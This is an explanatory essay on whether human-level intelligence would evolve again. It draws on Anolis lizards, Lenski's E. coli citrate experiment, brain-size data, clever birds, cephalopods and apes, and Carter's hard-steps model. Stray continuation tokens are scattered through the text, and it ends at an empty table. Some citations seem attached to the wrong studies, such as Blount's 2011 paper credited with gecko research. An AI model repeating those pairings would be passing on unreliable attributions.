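The best-known natural replay of evolution involves *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. These islands have about 120 species, and biologists sort most of them into six types by where they live and how they are built. One type has short legs and lives on twigs, for example, while another has long legs and lives low on tree trunks and on the ground. Cuba and Hispaniola have all six types, Puerto Rico has five and Jamaica has four. In 1998, Jonathan Losos and colleagues used DNA to reconstruct the lizards' family tree and found that the types had mostly evolved separately on each island.

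Losos and Beatty both took this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that it doesn't test his claim, because the lizards on the separate islands all started from an *Anolis* and so shared an inheritance. This weakness is common in the evidence. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) notes that many classic examples of repeated evolution involve close relatives.

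Like *Anolis* lizards in the Caribbean, day geckos have spread repeatedly across tropical islands in the Indian Ocean, under seemingly similar conditions. But Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes research finding that day geckos evolved a different set of types than *Anolis* lizards did and divided up their habitats differently. The islands may differ in some way that matters to lizards, but the comparison suggests that the repeated pattern in the Caribbean depends partly on *Anolis* being the starting point.

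Blount also describes a study of self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. Programs with no evolutionary history evolved into many different, well-adapted forms. As they accumulated history, their later evolution became more predictable. Repetition can therefore result from contingency, because earlier accidents have ruled out most alternatives.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski began the experiment that comes closest to replaying evolution. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor, identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Each day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can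 later revive and let evolve again.

For years the flasks looked like evidence against Gould. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, after 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, as measured by how fast the bacteria grow in direct competition, but any two populations usually differed by only a few percent. All twelve evolved larger cells and lost the ability to live on a sugar called ribose. At least three genes acquired mutations in every population. Blount cautions that we should expect such similarities when identical bacteria compete for essentially one food.

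The flasks also contained another possible food, citrate. The liquid follows a 1950 recipe that has about twelve citrate molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have long used this inability to identify the species.

In January 2003, one of the flasks turned unusually cloudy, which normally means contamination. The researchers threw the population out and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. This time they tested the bacteria and found that they were descended from the original strain but could now grow on citrate. The ability had first appeared, in a weak form, around generation 31,000, and none of the other eleven populations had it.

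### Replaying the citrate mutation

Blount considered two explanations. Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time and in any flask, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it more likely to evolve. To find out, he revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and looked for any that newly evolved the ability to use citrate.

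He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. (At its starting density, one flask would need about 46 years to produce that many cells.) He also found none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. The replays did produce 19 new citrate users, but all came from later samples, so the population's history had made a difference. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that no sample from before generation 20,000 ever produced one.

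The mutation was a copying error. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but normally uses it only when oxygen is absent. The error put a second copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Later mutations made the bacteria much better at using citrate, and the population grew several-fold.

### Was it the history or the conditions?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich argued in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016) that citrate use had taken so long to evolve only because of how Lenski ran his experiment. They gave bacteria citrate as their only food, or added a little glucose or glycerol and moved them to fresh flasks once a week instead of once a day. Citrate use evolved independently 46 times. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and further improvements came within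 100. Six of the 46 cases came from Lenski's original strain, after 63 days. The bacteria whose DNA they sequenced had the same kind of mutation as Lenski's citrate users.

This shows that citrate use isn't always hard to evolve, but history could still have mattered in Lenski's flasks. Leon and colleagues explain how both results can be right. They inserted the citrate mutation into bacteria from different generations and had them compete against otherwise identical bacteria without it.

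The mutation increased fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, which was barely detectable, and by about 2.4% in the bacteria in which it had evolved. Of 23 other samples tested from the same population, the mutation was harmful in 11, and in five it reduced fitness by more than 20%. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that this kind of contingency, in which earlier mutations make later ones succeed or fail, is possible only if a mutation's effect depends on the mutations that came before it.

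Competition was the other obstacle. In the early years, many mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1%, so bacteria with the citrate mutation would almost certainly have lost to bacteria with one of these mutations. By generation 29,000, the bacteria had already acquired most of the large improvements, and a 2.4% improvement was among the largest still available. The citrate users could then survive long enough to acquire the mutations that made citrate really useful.

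In the 2016 experiments, bacteria that couldn't use citrate spent days or weeks with almost nothing to eat. Under those conditions, even an inefficient way of using citrate is a huge advantage, whatever other mutations a cell has. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks go without glucose for only 16 to 18 hours a day.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde still reject contingency as the explanation and blame a defect in Lenski's strain. Each time the transport protein brings in citrate, it pushes out another useful molecule, such as succinate. Other strains can recover the succinate, but Lenski's has a broken gene and needs an extra mutation to do so. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had chosen a different common laboratory strain.

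They may well be right, but the outcome would then depend on a small difference at the start, which is what Beatty means by causal dependence. The defect also can't explain the replays by itself, because the early and late samples from before citrate use evolved had all inherited it. The other eleven populations have continued to evolve, and Minnich and Hovde report that none has produced a citrate user.

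### From citrate to science

Body shape is probably the kind of trait most likely to repeat, because any slight improvement in streamlining helps a swimmer immediately, and water resists motion in the same way everywhere. Blount suggests that contingency matters most for innovations that need groundwork first, because selection can't favour the groundwork for a benefit that comes later. Human-level intelligence surely needed a lot of groundwork, so in this respect it is more like citrate use than a dolphin's shape.

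Whether evolution would repeat a result can depend heavily on how many difficult steps it takes, even if each step is no harder than the last. Suppose a trait needs several innovations in a row, each with a 1 in 12 chance of evolving in the time available, like citrate use in the flasks. A trait that needs three would evolve in 1 lineage out of 1,728, so we should expect about six successes among 10,000 lineages. A trait that needs six would evolve in about 1 in 3 million, so the chance of even one success among 10,000 lineages would be only 0.3%.

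But this may be too pessimistic. Lenski's bacteria don't exchange genes, so two useful mutations in different cells can't come together in one descendant, as they can in animals that reproduce sexually. The conditions in the flasks also hardly change. In the 2016 experiments, a different feeding schedule made a rare innovation routine. If favourable circumstances gave each of the six steps a 90% chance, over half of all lineages would complete the series.

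In other ways the bacteria make innovation look too easy, because they already had the gene they needed and mainly had to switch it on in new circumstances. Apes had no unused gene that could give them human-level intelligence. Powell and Mariscal doubt that laboratory experiments on microbes reveal much about large changes in animals over millions of years, and the difference is certainly enormous. The experiment is better evidence that contingency can matter even under nearly identical conditions than of how often it matters elsewhere.

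Evolution also favours a step towards intelligence only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. When Coyne told a vet that his pet skunk was stupid, the vet replied that it was perfectly adapted for being a skunk. A cleverer skunk might leave fewer offspring because a bigger brain would need more energy. Coyne thinks our ancestors became an exception partly because African forests dried out and gave way to grassland, where apes began to walk upright. If so, the likelihood of human-level intelligence depends partly on how often a suitable animal faces a change like that.

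## How near have other animals come to human-level intelligence?

In a 1995 newsletter debate with Sagan, Mayr estimated that Earth has had perhaps 50 billion species, and that only one acquired the kind of intelligence a civilisation needs. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved scores of times. He suggested that the difference arose either because selection doesn't favour high intelligence or because high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

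Sagan replied that intelligence is usually an advantage, and that animals in the fossil record have tended to become more intelligent over time. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become intelligent. Sagan then pointed out that we descend from bacteria and other single-celled creatures, so some of those lineages had become intelligent. Lineweaver thinks this misses Mayr's point, which was about today's bacteria and their ancestors since the split from our lineage. Those bacteria have had about 3 billion years to become intelligent.

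But Sagan's remark exposes a problem with Mayr's count. It counts all our ancestors, from the first cell to *Homo erectus*, among the 50 billion failures, even though humans would not exist without them. It also adds a failure when a beetle species splits in two, although the split provides little new evidence. It is more useful to ask how many separate lineages got part of the way to human-level intelligence, and how far each got.

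### Jerison's curve

Frank Drake, the astronomer who in 1960 carried out the first radio search for alien civilisations, went further than Sagan. When Lineweaver asked him on a flight for his best evidence, Drake said that brains had grown steadily throughout the fossil record, in "all varieties of animals". He added that mass extinctions hadn't reversed this growth and may have sped it up, because cleverer animals are better at surviving sudden change.

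Drake was relying mainly on Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and fossil animals. Large animals tend to have large brains, so Jerison used the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is brain size relative to the size expected for an animal of that body weight. With brain weight $E$ and body weight $P$ in grams, a common version is

$$\text{EQ}=\frac{E}{0.12\,P^{2/3}}$$

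An average mammal scores 1. Typical weights give these results:

| Animal | Body | Expected brain | Actual brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 194 g | 1,350 g | 7.0 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 200 kg | 410 g | 1,600 g | 3.9 |
| Chimpanzee | 45 kg | 152 g | 400 g | 2.6 |
| Gorilla | 120 kg | 292 g | 500 g | 1.7 |
| Raven | 1.2 kg | 14 g | 14 g | 1.0 |

When Jerison plotted EQ over the past 200 million years, several lines rose towards the present, and the human line ended highest. On Lineweaver's figures, the last common ancestor of dolphins and humans, about 85 million years ago, had an EQ of only 0.2. (He puts living dolphins level with humans at about 8, which is roughly double the usual figure for dolphins.)

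The table shows that EQ is only a rough guide to intelligence. Ravens are much better at solving problems than an average mammal, and nobody thinks gorillas are much less intelligent than chimpanzees. The formula also misjudges very large animals. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) compared 4,679 species, from insects to whales, and found that brain size increases more slowly with body size in larger animals. A sperm whale's brain weighs 7.8 kilograms. That is small compared with the 12 kilograms predicted by the traditional straight line (on logarithmic axes), but slightly larger than the roughly 7 kilograms predicted by the paper's curve.

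### Is there a trend towards bigger brains?

Lineweaver's first objection to Jerison's curve is that people chose to plot EQ because humans have the highest one. Elephants could likewise plot a "nasalization quotient" for their own ancestors. It would rise towards the present, but that wouldn't show that evolution favours long noses.

This is a good reason to ignore the human lineage, since a lineage chosen for its large brain was bound to show brain growth. But it isn't a reason to ignore the others. Lineweaver acknowledges that birds, dolphins, and the group containing carnivores and hoofed mammals also evolved larger brains relative to their body size after separating from our lineage.

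He also objects that some of Jerison's lines represent one species while others represent thousands. A fairer test would include as many species as possible and treat them alike. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, did this for 1,504 mammals. They estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the family tree, then checked whether species whose ancestors had changed most also had the largest brains for their bodies. If relative brain size had increased and decreased equally, the two would be unrelated.

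They found a trend towards larger brains in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. That rules out Drake's claim about all varieties of animals, at least for mammals. It also doesn't fit Lineweaver's view that monkeys and apes stayed at about the same EQ after separating from our lineage. In primates, brain mass increased along more than 80% of branches, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%. The rate of change on the branch leading to humans was 23 times the background rate for mammals.

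Brains can also grow without a lasting trend. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* reports that relative brain size increased twice in elephants and their extinct relatives, both times during major environmental change in Africa. A trend in an order also may not hold for every group within it. According to *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, cats show little sign of relative brain growth over their entire history, although dogs and their relatives show an accelerating increase.

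Drake's claim about extinctions fits the most famous case poorly. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand and colleagues (2022) found that mammals' relative brain size fell after the dinosaurs died out, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. SABC News reports that the team scanned 28 fossils from the first ten million years after the extinction and 96 from the next epoch. It was only in that later epoch that several lineages independently evolved much larger brains, perhaps because competition had become fiercer.

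More recent extinctions support Drake better. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compares 50 mammal species that died out around the end of the last ice age or later with 291 living species. The survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct species of similar size. The difference falls to 14% after a correction for ancestry, because much of it reflects which families died out. Humans probably caused many of these extinctions, so they may be weak evidence of how brains help an animal survive an asteroid.

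Lineweaver's last objection is that a high EQ may have little to do with building radio telescopes. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, reports that birds and primates with larger relative brains invent new behaviours more often, but that brain size explains only about 13% to 18% of the variation. The best reply to Lineweaver is therefore that large brains may be necessary but not sufficient, and we have to look at how animals behave to see what else is needed.

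### Crows and parrots

In 1921, people in Swaythling, in southern England, noticed blue tits opening milk bottles and drinking the cream. By 1949, observers had reported this in hundreds of places. Lefebvre's group has collected more than 2,300 such innovations in birds. The genus of crows and ravens is furthest above average in its number of innovations, after correcting for how much researchers study each group.

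New Caledonian crows cut hooked tools from plants and use them to pull insects out of holes. Part of this ability seems to be inherited, because hand-raised crows that had never seen another bird use a tool still began probing holes with sticks. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that rooks, by contrast, don't use tools in the wild but can use and modify them in captivity.

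Ravens provide some of the best-known evidence of planning. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box with a particular stone. They then took the box away and let the ravens choose one object from a tray. The ravens usually took the stone and used it when the box came back, even after a delay of 17 hours.

Sceptics replied that training had repeatedly paired the stone with food, so the ravens might have taken it because they had learned to value it, without imagining the future at all. Johan Lind (2018) showed that a computer model of ordinary reward learning could reproduce much of the result. The ravens still did something useful for the future, but the experiment doesn't establish how. (Samples are also small in this field. In the studies of young crows and their relatives that Miller and colleagues compare on tracking hidden objects, the groups range from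 five to 19 birds.)

Bugnyar (2023), in *Why are ravens smart?*, notes that until the last few decades, nearly all the evidence for ravens' intelligence was anecdotal. He thinks their social lives helped this intelligence evolve. Young ravens feed in groups whose members come and go, so they have to remember many individuals and who outranks whom.

Birds are also a good test of Lineweaver's objection that lineages on Earth share too much inherited biology for their similarities to have evolved independently. Our last common ancestor with birds lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals have a neocortex, a sheet of six layers of neurons that handles much of perception and reasoning. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, although *Conscious birds* describes cortex-like layers and columns in the parts of their brains that process sensory information.

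According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), scientists had argued for decades about whether the neocortex in mammals and similar brain circuits in birds had a common origin. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten found the resemblance between these circuits and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the bird and mammal structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

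Two studies published in 2025 combined these approaches. In one, Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were similar, but the neurons formed at different times and in different places. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) reports that the neurons that process sensory information also use different sets of genes. The other study found that birds share most types of inhibitory neurons (which quiet other neurons) with mammals, but few types of excitatory neurons.

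So birds and mammals evolved similar circuits largely separately, but from some of the same parts. A third study found stretches of DNA that help control the development of these regions in mice, chickens and humans. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs during vertebrate forebrain evolution* likewise describes many forebrain cell types as deeply conserved across vertebrates. Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

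The 2025 studies mainly show that the groundwork for advanced intelligence evolved more than once. Crows and parrots then went further than other birds, as apes did among mammals. The studies do not directly compare clever birds with clever mammals, because the birds studied were chickens, which have these circuits but cannot do what a raven does.

Birds' small brains are less of a handicap than they look, because their neurons are very densely packed. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the part of the brain that corresponds roughly to our cortex, and 1.9 billion in a macaw's. The macaw has more than a macaque monkey, but far fewer than the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex.

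### Octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses are much more distant relatives of ours than crows are. Our last common ancestor with them lived around 600 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, perhaps without a brain. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons. Octopuses can open jars, escape from tanks and carry shells to hide under.

Octopuses seem to have evolved their intelligence partly by an unusual genetic route. O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann (2018), in *The Current State of Cephalopod Science*, explain that octopuses have many extra copies of genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons connect correctly. Vertebrates were the only other animals known to have expanded this gene family, so the two lineages converged even in some of their molecular changes.

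Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish also heavily edit their RNA, the working copy of a gene from which cells make proteins. In one octopus's nervous system, 11% to 13% of edits change the protein, compared with under 1% in mammals. Editing lets these animals make more kinds of protein from the same genes. But the DNA around the editing sites has to stay nearly constant, which seems to slow the evolution of those genes.

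The behavioural evidence for octopus intelligence is weaker than the animals' reputation suggests. Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto (1992) trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one. Other octopuses that watched them tended to attack the same colour afterwards. Critics suggested that watching may just have drawn the observers' attention to one of the balls, which would be a much simpler kind of learning than copying a skill.

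Cuttlefish have done well on a test of self-control. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) gave six of them a choice between a piece of prawn immediately and a live shrimp, which they preferred, after a delay. The longest delay each animal would tolerate ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Chimpanzees can wait for similar periods. But cuttlefish spend much of their lives sitting still in camouflage, so waiting may come easily to them for reasons unrelated to planning. In *Time in mind*, Pendleton and Clayton (2026) treat crows and cephalopods as evidence that memory for past events and planning evolved widely, but leave open whether similar pressures produced these abilities.

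The most serious obstacle for octopuses is probably that their way of life gives them almost no chance to pass on what they learn. Most live for only a year or two, usually alone, and mothers typically die around the time their eggs hatch.

### Dolphins

Dolphins have very large brains, live long lives in large groups, and stay with their mothers for years. Researchers usually describe two bursts of growth in brain size relative to body size during the evolution of whales and dolphins, but Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that part of this pattern came from inconsistent methods of estimating the weight of extinct species.

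Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, about twice as many as a human. Other researchers doubt the figure, but if it is even roughly right, having many cortical neurons isn't enough for a species to develop science.

In Shark Bay, Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges on their beaks to protect themselves while they search the seabed for fish. Daughters mostly learn this from their mothers. Each dolphin also has its own whistle, and Stephanie King and Vincent Janik (2013) found that wild dolphins call back when they hear a copy of their own whistle, much as people respond to their names.

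In the 1980s, Louis Herman and colleagues taught a dolphin called Akeakamai a set of gestures. She could respond correctly to new combinations, and distinguished an instruction to take a surfboard to a person from one to take the person to the surfboard. This resembled an understanding of grammar, but Ronald Schusterman's group taught a sea lion to do something similar and argued that both animals could be following a few learned rules about which gesture comes first. Neither animal used the gestures to communicate anything itself.

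### Other apes

According to Lefebvre, chimpanzees account for 60% of the innovations in the main database on primates, and great apes as a whole account for 75%. Chimpanzees still stand out after a correction for the greater attention they get from researchers. They make tools, cooperate in hunts, and have local traditions that differ between neighbouring groups.

The archaeologist Nicholas Toth showed Kanzi, a captive bonobo, how to strike sharp flakes from a stone and use them to cut a cord around a box of food. Kanzi then found his own method, throwing the stone at a hard floor. Sagan overstated this when he wrote that Kanzi had discovered how to make stone tools. In a later experiment, chimpanzees that had received no such demonstration never made flakes.

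Julio Mercader and colleagues (2007) excavated stones in Côte d'Ivoire that chimpanzees had used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago. Chimpanzees there still crack nuts with stones, whereas people went from early bronze tools to spacecraft over roughly the same period.

Chimpanzees can at least learn some skills that they don't invent for themselves. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees a machine that released peanuts if they put a ball into a drawer and closed it. None of them worked out how to use it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the skill. Like the bumblebee experiment with the two tabs, this one is limited because humans supplied the invention.

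### Our extinct relatives

Extinct hominins (species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees) came much closer. The fossil data that Lefebvre presents show that hominin brains grew fairly steadily for about 3 million years, whereas Mayr thought our large brain had appeared suddenly, in the last 300,000 years or so.

Some of this growth happened separately in different lineages. The ancestors of Neanderthals and of *Homo sapiens* had probably separated by 500,000 years ago. Early relatives of Neanderthals at Sima de los Huesos, in Spain, had brains of around 1,240 cubic centimetres, while later Neanderthals averaged at least 1,400, similar to people today. On Java, late *Homo erectus* also had larger brains than the first ones there.

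But brain growth wasn't inevitable. *Homo naledi* was still living in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and stood about a metre tall, had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, notes that its tools were as advanced as those of species with brains three times as large. This is less surprising given that many of the tools were simple flakes. Still, the comparison suggests that brain size is a poor measure of technology even among our closest relatives.

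These cases repeat only the last stage in the evolution of human-level intelligence. All these hominins inherited hands, upright walking and probably stone tools from common ancestors, so their similarities are examples of parallel evolution. Neanderthals and our own ancestors also interbred. A large-brained toolmaker looks quite likely to evolve from an early *Homo*, but these cases provide very little evidence about how likely one was to evolve from the first mammals.

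Neanderthals may have had human-level intelligence. They hunted large animals, used fire and made glue from birch bark. They had no farms or writing when they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, but *Homo sapiens* had neither at that time. They might have developed science if they had survived, though nobody knows how much of our capacity for language they shared.

Mayr observed that of at least 20 human civilisations, only one developed radio. Sagan replied that the Spanish destroyed Aztec civilisation before anyone could see what it would become. Sagan's point seems stronger, since people in several parts of the world independently invented farming, cities and writing within a few thousand years. Once a species can do what humans could do 12,000 years ago, the later steps towards technology may be comparatively easy.

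### The dinosauroid

In 1982 the palaeontologist Dale Russell asked what might have happened if the asteroid had missed. He started from *Troodon*, a small, upright dinosaur with grasping hands and forward-facing eyes. According to Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man*, its EQ may have been about five times that of an average dinosaur. Russell imagined its descendants' brains continuing to grow, and he and the artist Ron Séguin built a model of the result, the "dinosauroid". It stood upright without a tail and looked rather like a green human.

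The model's humanlike body is its weakest part. *Troodon* already walked on two legs by balancing its body against its tail, and a larger brain would not obviously have required its descendants to lose the tail. Projecting further brain growth is also risky, as Lineweaver's example of noses illustrates. *Troodon*'s brain was unusually large for a dinosaur, but only comparable to the brains of some living birds.

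The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2023) made a bolder claim about larger dinosaurs. She estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about 3 billion neurons in its forebrain, as many as a baboon, and suggested that it might have been as intelligent. The number of neurons in an extinct animal's forebrain has to come from a calculation like

$$N = V \times b \times f \times d$$

where $V$ is the volume of the space inside the skull, $b$ is the share of it that the brain filled, $f$ is the forebrain's share of the brain, and $d$ is the number of neurons per unit of volume. Only $V$ comes directly from the fossil.

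Kai Caspar and colleagues (2024) disputed the other numbers. An adult crocodile's brain fills only about a third of its braincase, and reptiles have far fewer neurons than birds with brains of the same size. If *Tyrannosaurus* was more like a crocodile in both respects, it had only a few hundred million forebrain neurons. Because the two factors multiply, a threefold error in each changes the estimate ninefold. Caspar and colleagues also doubted that anyone can infer an extinct animal's behavior from neuron counts alone, and the evidence from pilot whales suggests they're right.

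Birds are dinosaurs that survived the asteroid impact, and in the 66 million years since, some of them evolved into crows and parrots. Their wings may have kept them from following the path Russell imagined, because flight limits weight and leaves no hands free. But they show that a dinosaur brain could support far more intelligence than *Troodon* had.

### Four isolated landmasses

Lineweaver argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, many species should have evolved it independently on separate continents. Four landmasses were isolated long enough to make this a reasonable test, although some animals reached them by sea or air.

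| Landmass | Isolation | Strongest native candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | About 40 million years | Cockatoos | Social learning and problem-solving |
| South America | Most of the past 60 million years, until about 3 million years ago | Capuchin monkeys | Stone tools |
| Madagascar | Nearly 90 million years | Lemurs | Little tool use |
| New Zealand | About 80 million years | Kea parrots | Flexible problem-solving |

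None of them produced a technological species before people arrived. That is evidence against the view that intelligence nearly always evolves if it has enough time. If each landmass had a 50% chance, all four would fail only 6% of the time. But if each had a 10% chance, all four would fail about 66% of the time, so the test can't exclude a modest tendency towards human-level intelligence. (New Zealand and Madagascar are also much smaller than Africa, so they had fewer lineages that might have succeeded.)

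Coyne's claim that high intelligence didn't evolve in Australia is true of its mammals but somewhat less true of its birds. Songbirds, the group that includes crows, probably originated there, and parrots may have too. In Sydney, sulphur-crested cockatoos have learned to lift the lids of household bins. Barbara Klump and colleagues (2021) found that reports of this spread from three suburbs to 44 in under two years, in a pattern suggesting that the birds learned from one another.

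South America's capuchins are a stronger case than the cockatoos. Their lineage split from that of apes more than 40 million years ago, according to Lefebvre, yet they independently evolved high rates of innovation and tool use. Capuchins in Brazil crack nuts with stones and sometimes break off sharp flakes by accident, though nobody has seen them use the flakes.

But capuchins descend from monkeys that crossed the Atlantic, so they began with a primate's hands and eyes. South America's older mammals, including giant sloths and many hoofed animals, produced nothing similar. Starting as a primate isn't enough, though, since lemurs' ancestors reached Madagascar tens of millions of years ago and diversified there without becoming great toolmakers. The aye-aye evolved a brain that Arold describes as more altered from that of early mammals than ours is, but that change didn't bring it closer to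 science.

New Zealand had almost no land mammals except bats, which left many ecological niches open to birds. Its kea are curious parrots that are good at solving puzzles. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor (2020) trained six kea to prefer black tokens to orange ones, then drew a hidden token from each of two jars. The kea could use the proportions of black and orange tokens in the jars to judge which hidden token was more likely to be black. Apes had passed similar tests, but nobody had shown this ability in a bird.

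### Which abilities recur?

| Ability | Crows and parrots | Octopuses and cuttlefish | Dolphins | Other apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool use | Yes | Limited | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | Probably | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Probably |
| Learning skills from others | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended language | No | No | No | No |
| Cumulative technology | Little evidence | No | Little evidence | Little evidence |

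Learning, tool use and probably some planning have therefore evolved several times, in brains very different from ours. This makes it unlikely that each ingredient of human-level intelligence was a freak event. It doesn't show the same for the full combination, and Conway Morris himself came to stress the gap between humans and other animals. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* reports a later talk in which he argued that crows and chimpanzees will never match human abstraction or understand jokes. This seems to conflict with his earlier suggestion that such animals could have taken our place, though in the talk he may have meant only living animals, not their descendants.

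Arold returns to the first of Mayr's two explanations. Since many animals have the ingredients of human-like intelligence, he thinks selection usually works against combining them, because the emotional and social complexity that comes with such intelligence can be harmful. This is possible but hard to test. The gap between humans and other animals might equally come from the difficulty of evolving language.

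Some animals have parts of language. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and Arold notes that this learning involves some of the same genes as human speech. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues (2025) found that wild bonobos combine pairs of calls in ways that depend on the meanings of both. But people can build new sentences of almost any length and describe things that are absent, hypothetical or false, which no other animal is known to do.

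Language may matter so much because skills have to survive being passed on. Suppose that a population invents $i$ useful skills per generation, and that each existing skill has a chance $q$ of reaching the next one. The number of skills will level off at

$$S=\frac{i}{1-q}$$

With one new skill per generation, the population ends up with 10 skills if $q$ is 90%, 100 if it is 99%, and 1,000 if it is 99.9%. Small improvements in teaching can therefore produce large differences in technology between equally inventive populations. Each new skill may also make others easier to invent, which would widen the gap.

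The model unrealistically treats all skills alike. Chimpanzees have kept nut-cracking going for well over a hundred generations, so they can pass on a simple skill reliably. A young chimpanzee can watch the stone, the nut and the blow. It would be much harder to learn which rocks contain copper, and how hot the fire has to be to smelt it, by watching. Without language, most of what the discoverer knew would be lost when it died.

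## What does it show that human-level intelligence appeared only once?

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. Some people conclude that it must be very unlikely, since so many other lineages never evolved it. Others conclude that it can't be all that unlikely, since it evolved on the only planet we know well. People who make the second argument overlook that we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was.

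Suppose a million planets have animals. If human-level intelligence evolves on half of them, the inhabitants of 500,000 planets will eventually wonder how likely it was. If it evolves on one in 100,000, the inhabitants of about ten will. Either way, everyone who wonders will find that it evolved at least once on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers always come from places that produced observers.

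Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors. The same goes for anything else our existence required, such as the origin of life. Finding that such a step happened once on Earth is not evidence that it was either easy or hard.

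### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we can learn more from when we appeared than from the fact that we did. He compared how long evolution would typically take to produce observers on a planet like Earth, if it stayed habitable indefinitely, with how long such a planet actually stays habitable. The second depends on the planet's star. Nuclear fusion in the Sun has nothing to do with mutation and selection, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be similar. Evolution might typically need ten million years, or ten trillion.

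If evolution typically needed much less time to produce observers than the Sun provides, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet, but Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. It would be a coincidence if evolution typically needed about as much time as the Sun provides. If it needed far longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would usually produce them fairly late in the time available. Carter thought this last case fitted our situation best, and concluded that observers are very rare.

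He proposed that evolution would take so long because it had to get through one or more hard steps. A hard step is a transition that is necessary for human-level intelligence and unlikely to happen in the time a planet stays habitable.

Suppose that the first hard step happens at a low, constant rate $\lambda_1$. The chance that it has happened by time $t$ is then about $\lambda_1 t$. The second step, with rate $\lambda_2$, can't happen until the first has. If the first happens at time $s$, the second has only $t-s$ left, so the chance of completing both is about

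$$\int_0^t \lambda_1\lambda_2\,(t-s)\,ds=\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\,t^2}{2}$$

Every further step adds another factor of $t$, so the chance of completing $n$ steps rises as $t^n$. Now consider only the planets that complete all $n$ steps before their habitable window $T$ closes. The share of them that have finished by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The rates have cancelled out. Among successful planets, it makes no difference to the timing whether a step was a thousand-to-one chance or a trillion-to-one chance. The average finishing time is

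$$\int_0^T t\,\frac{n\,t^{n-1}}{T^n}\,dt=\frac{n}{n+1}\,T$$

A planet that completes all its hard steps does so, on average, halfway through its window if there is one step and 80% of the way through if there are four. Assuming humans arrived at the average time, 4.5 billion years into a window of $T$ billion years, the number of hard steps is $n=4.5/(T-4.5)$.

| Habitable window, in billion years | Implied number of hard steps | Chance of finishing by 4.5 with 1 step | With 5 steps | With 10 steps |
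|---|---|---|---|---|
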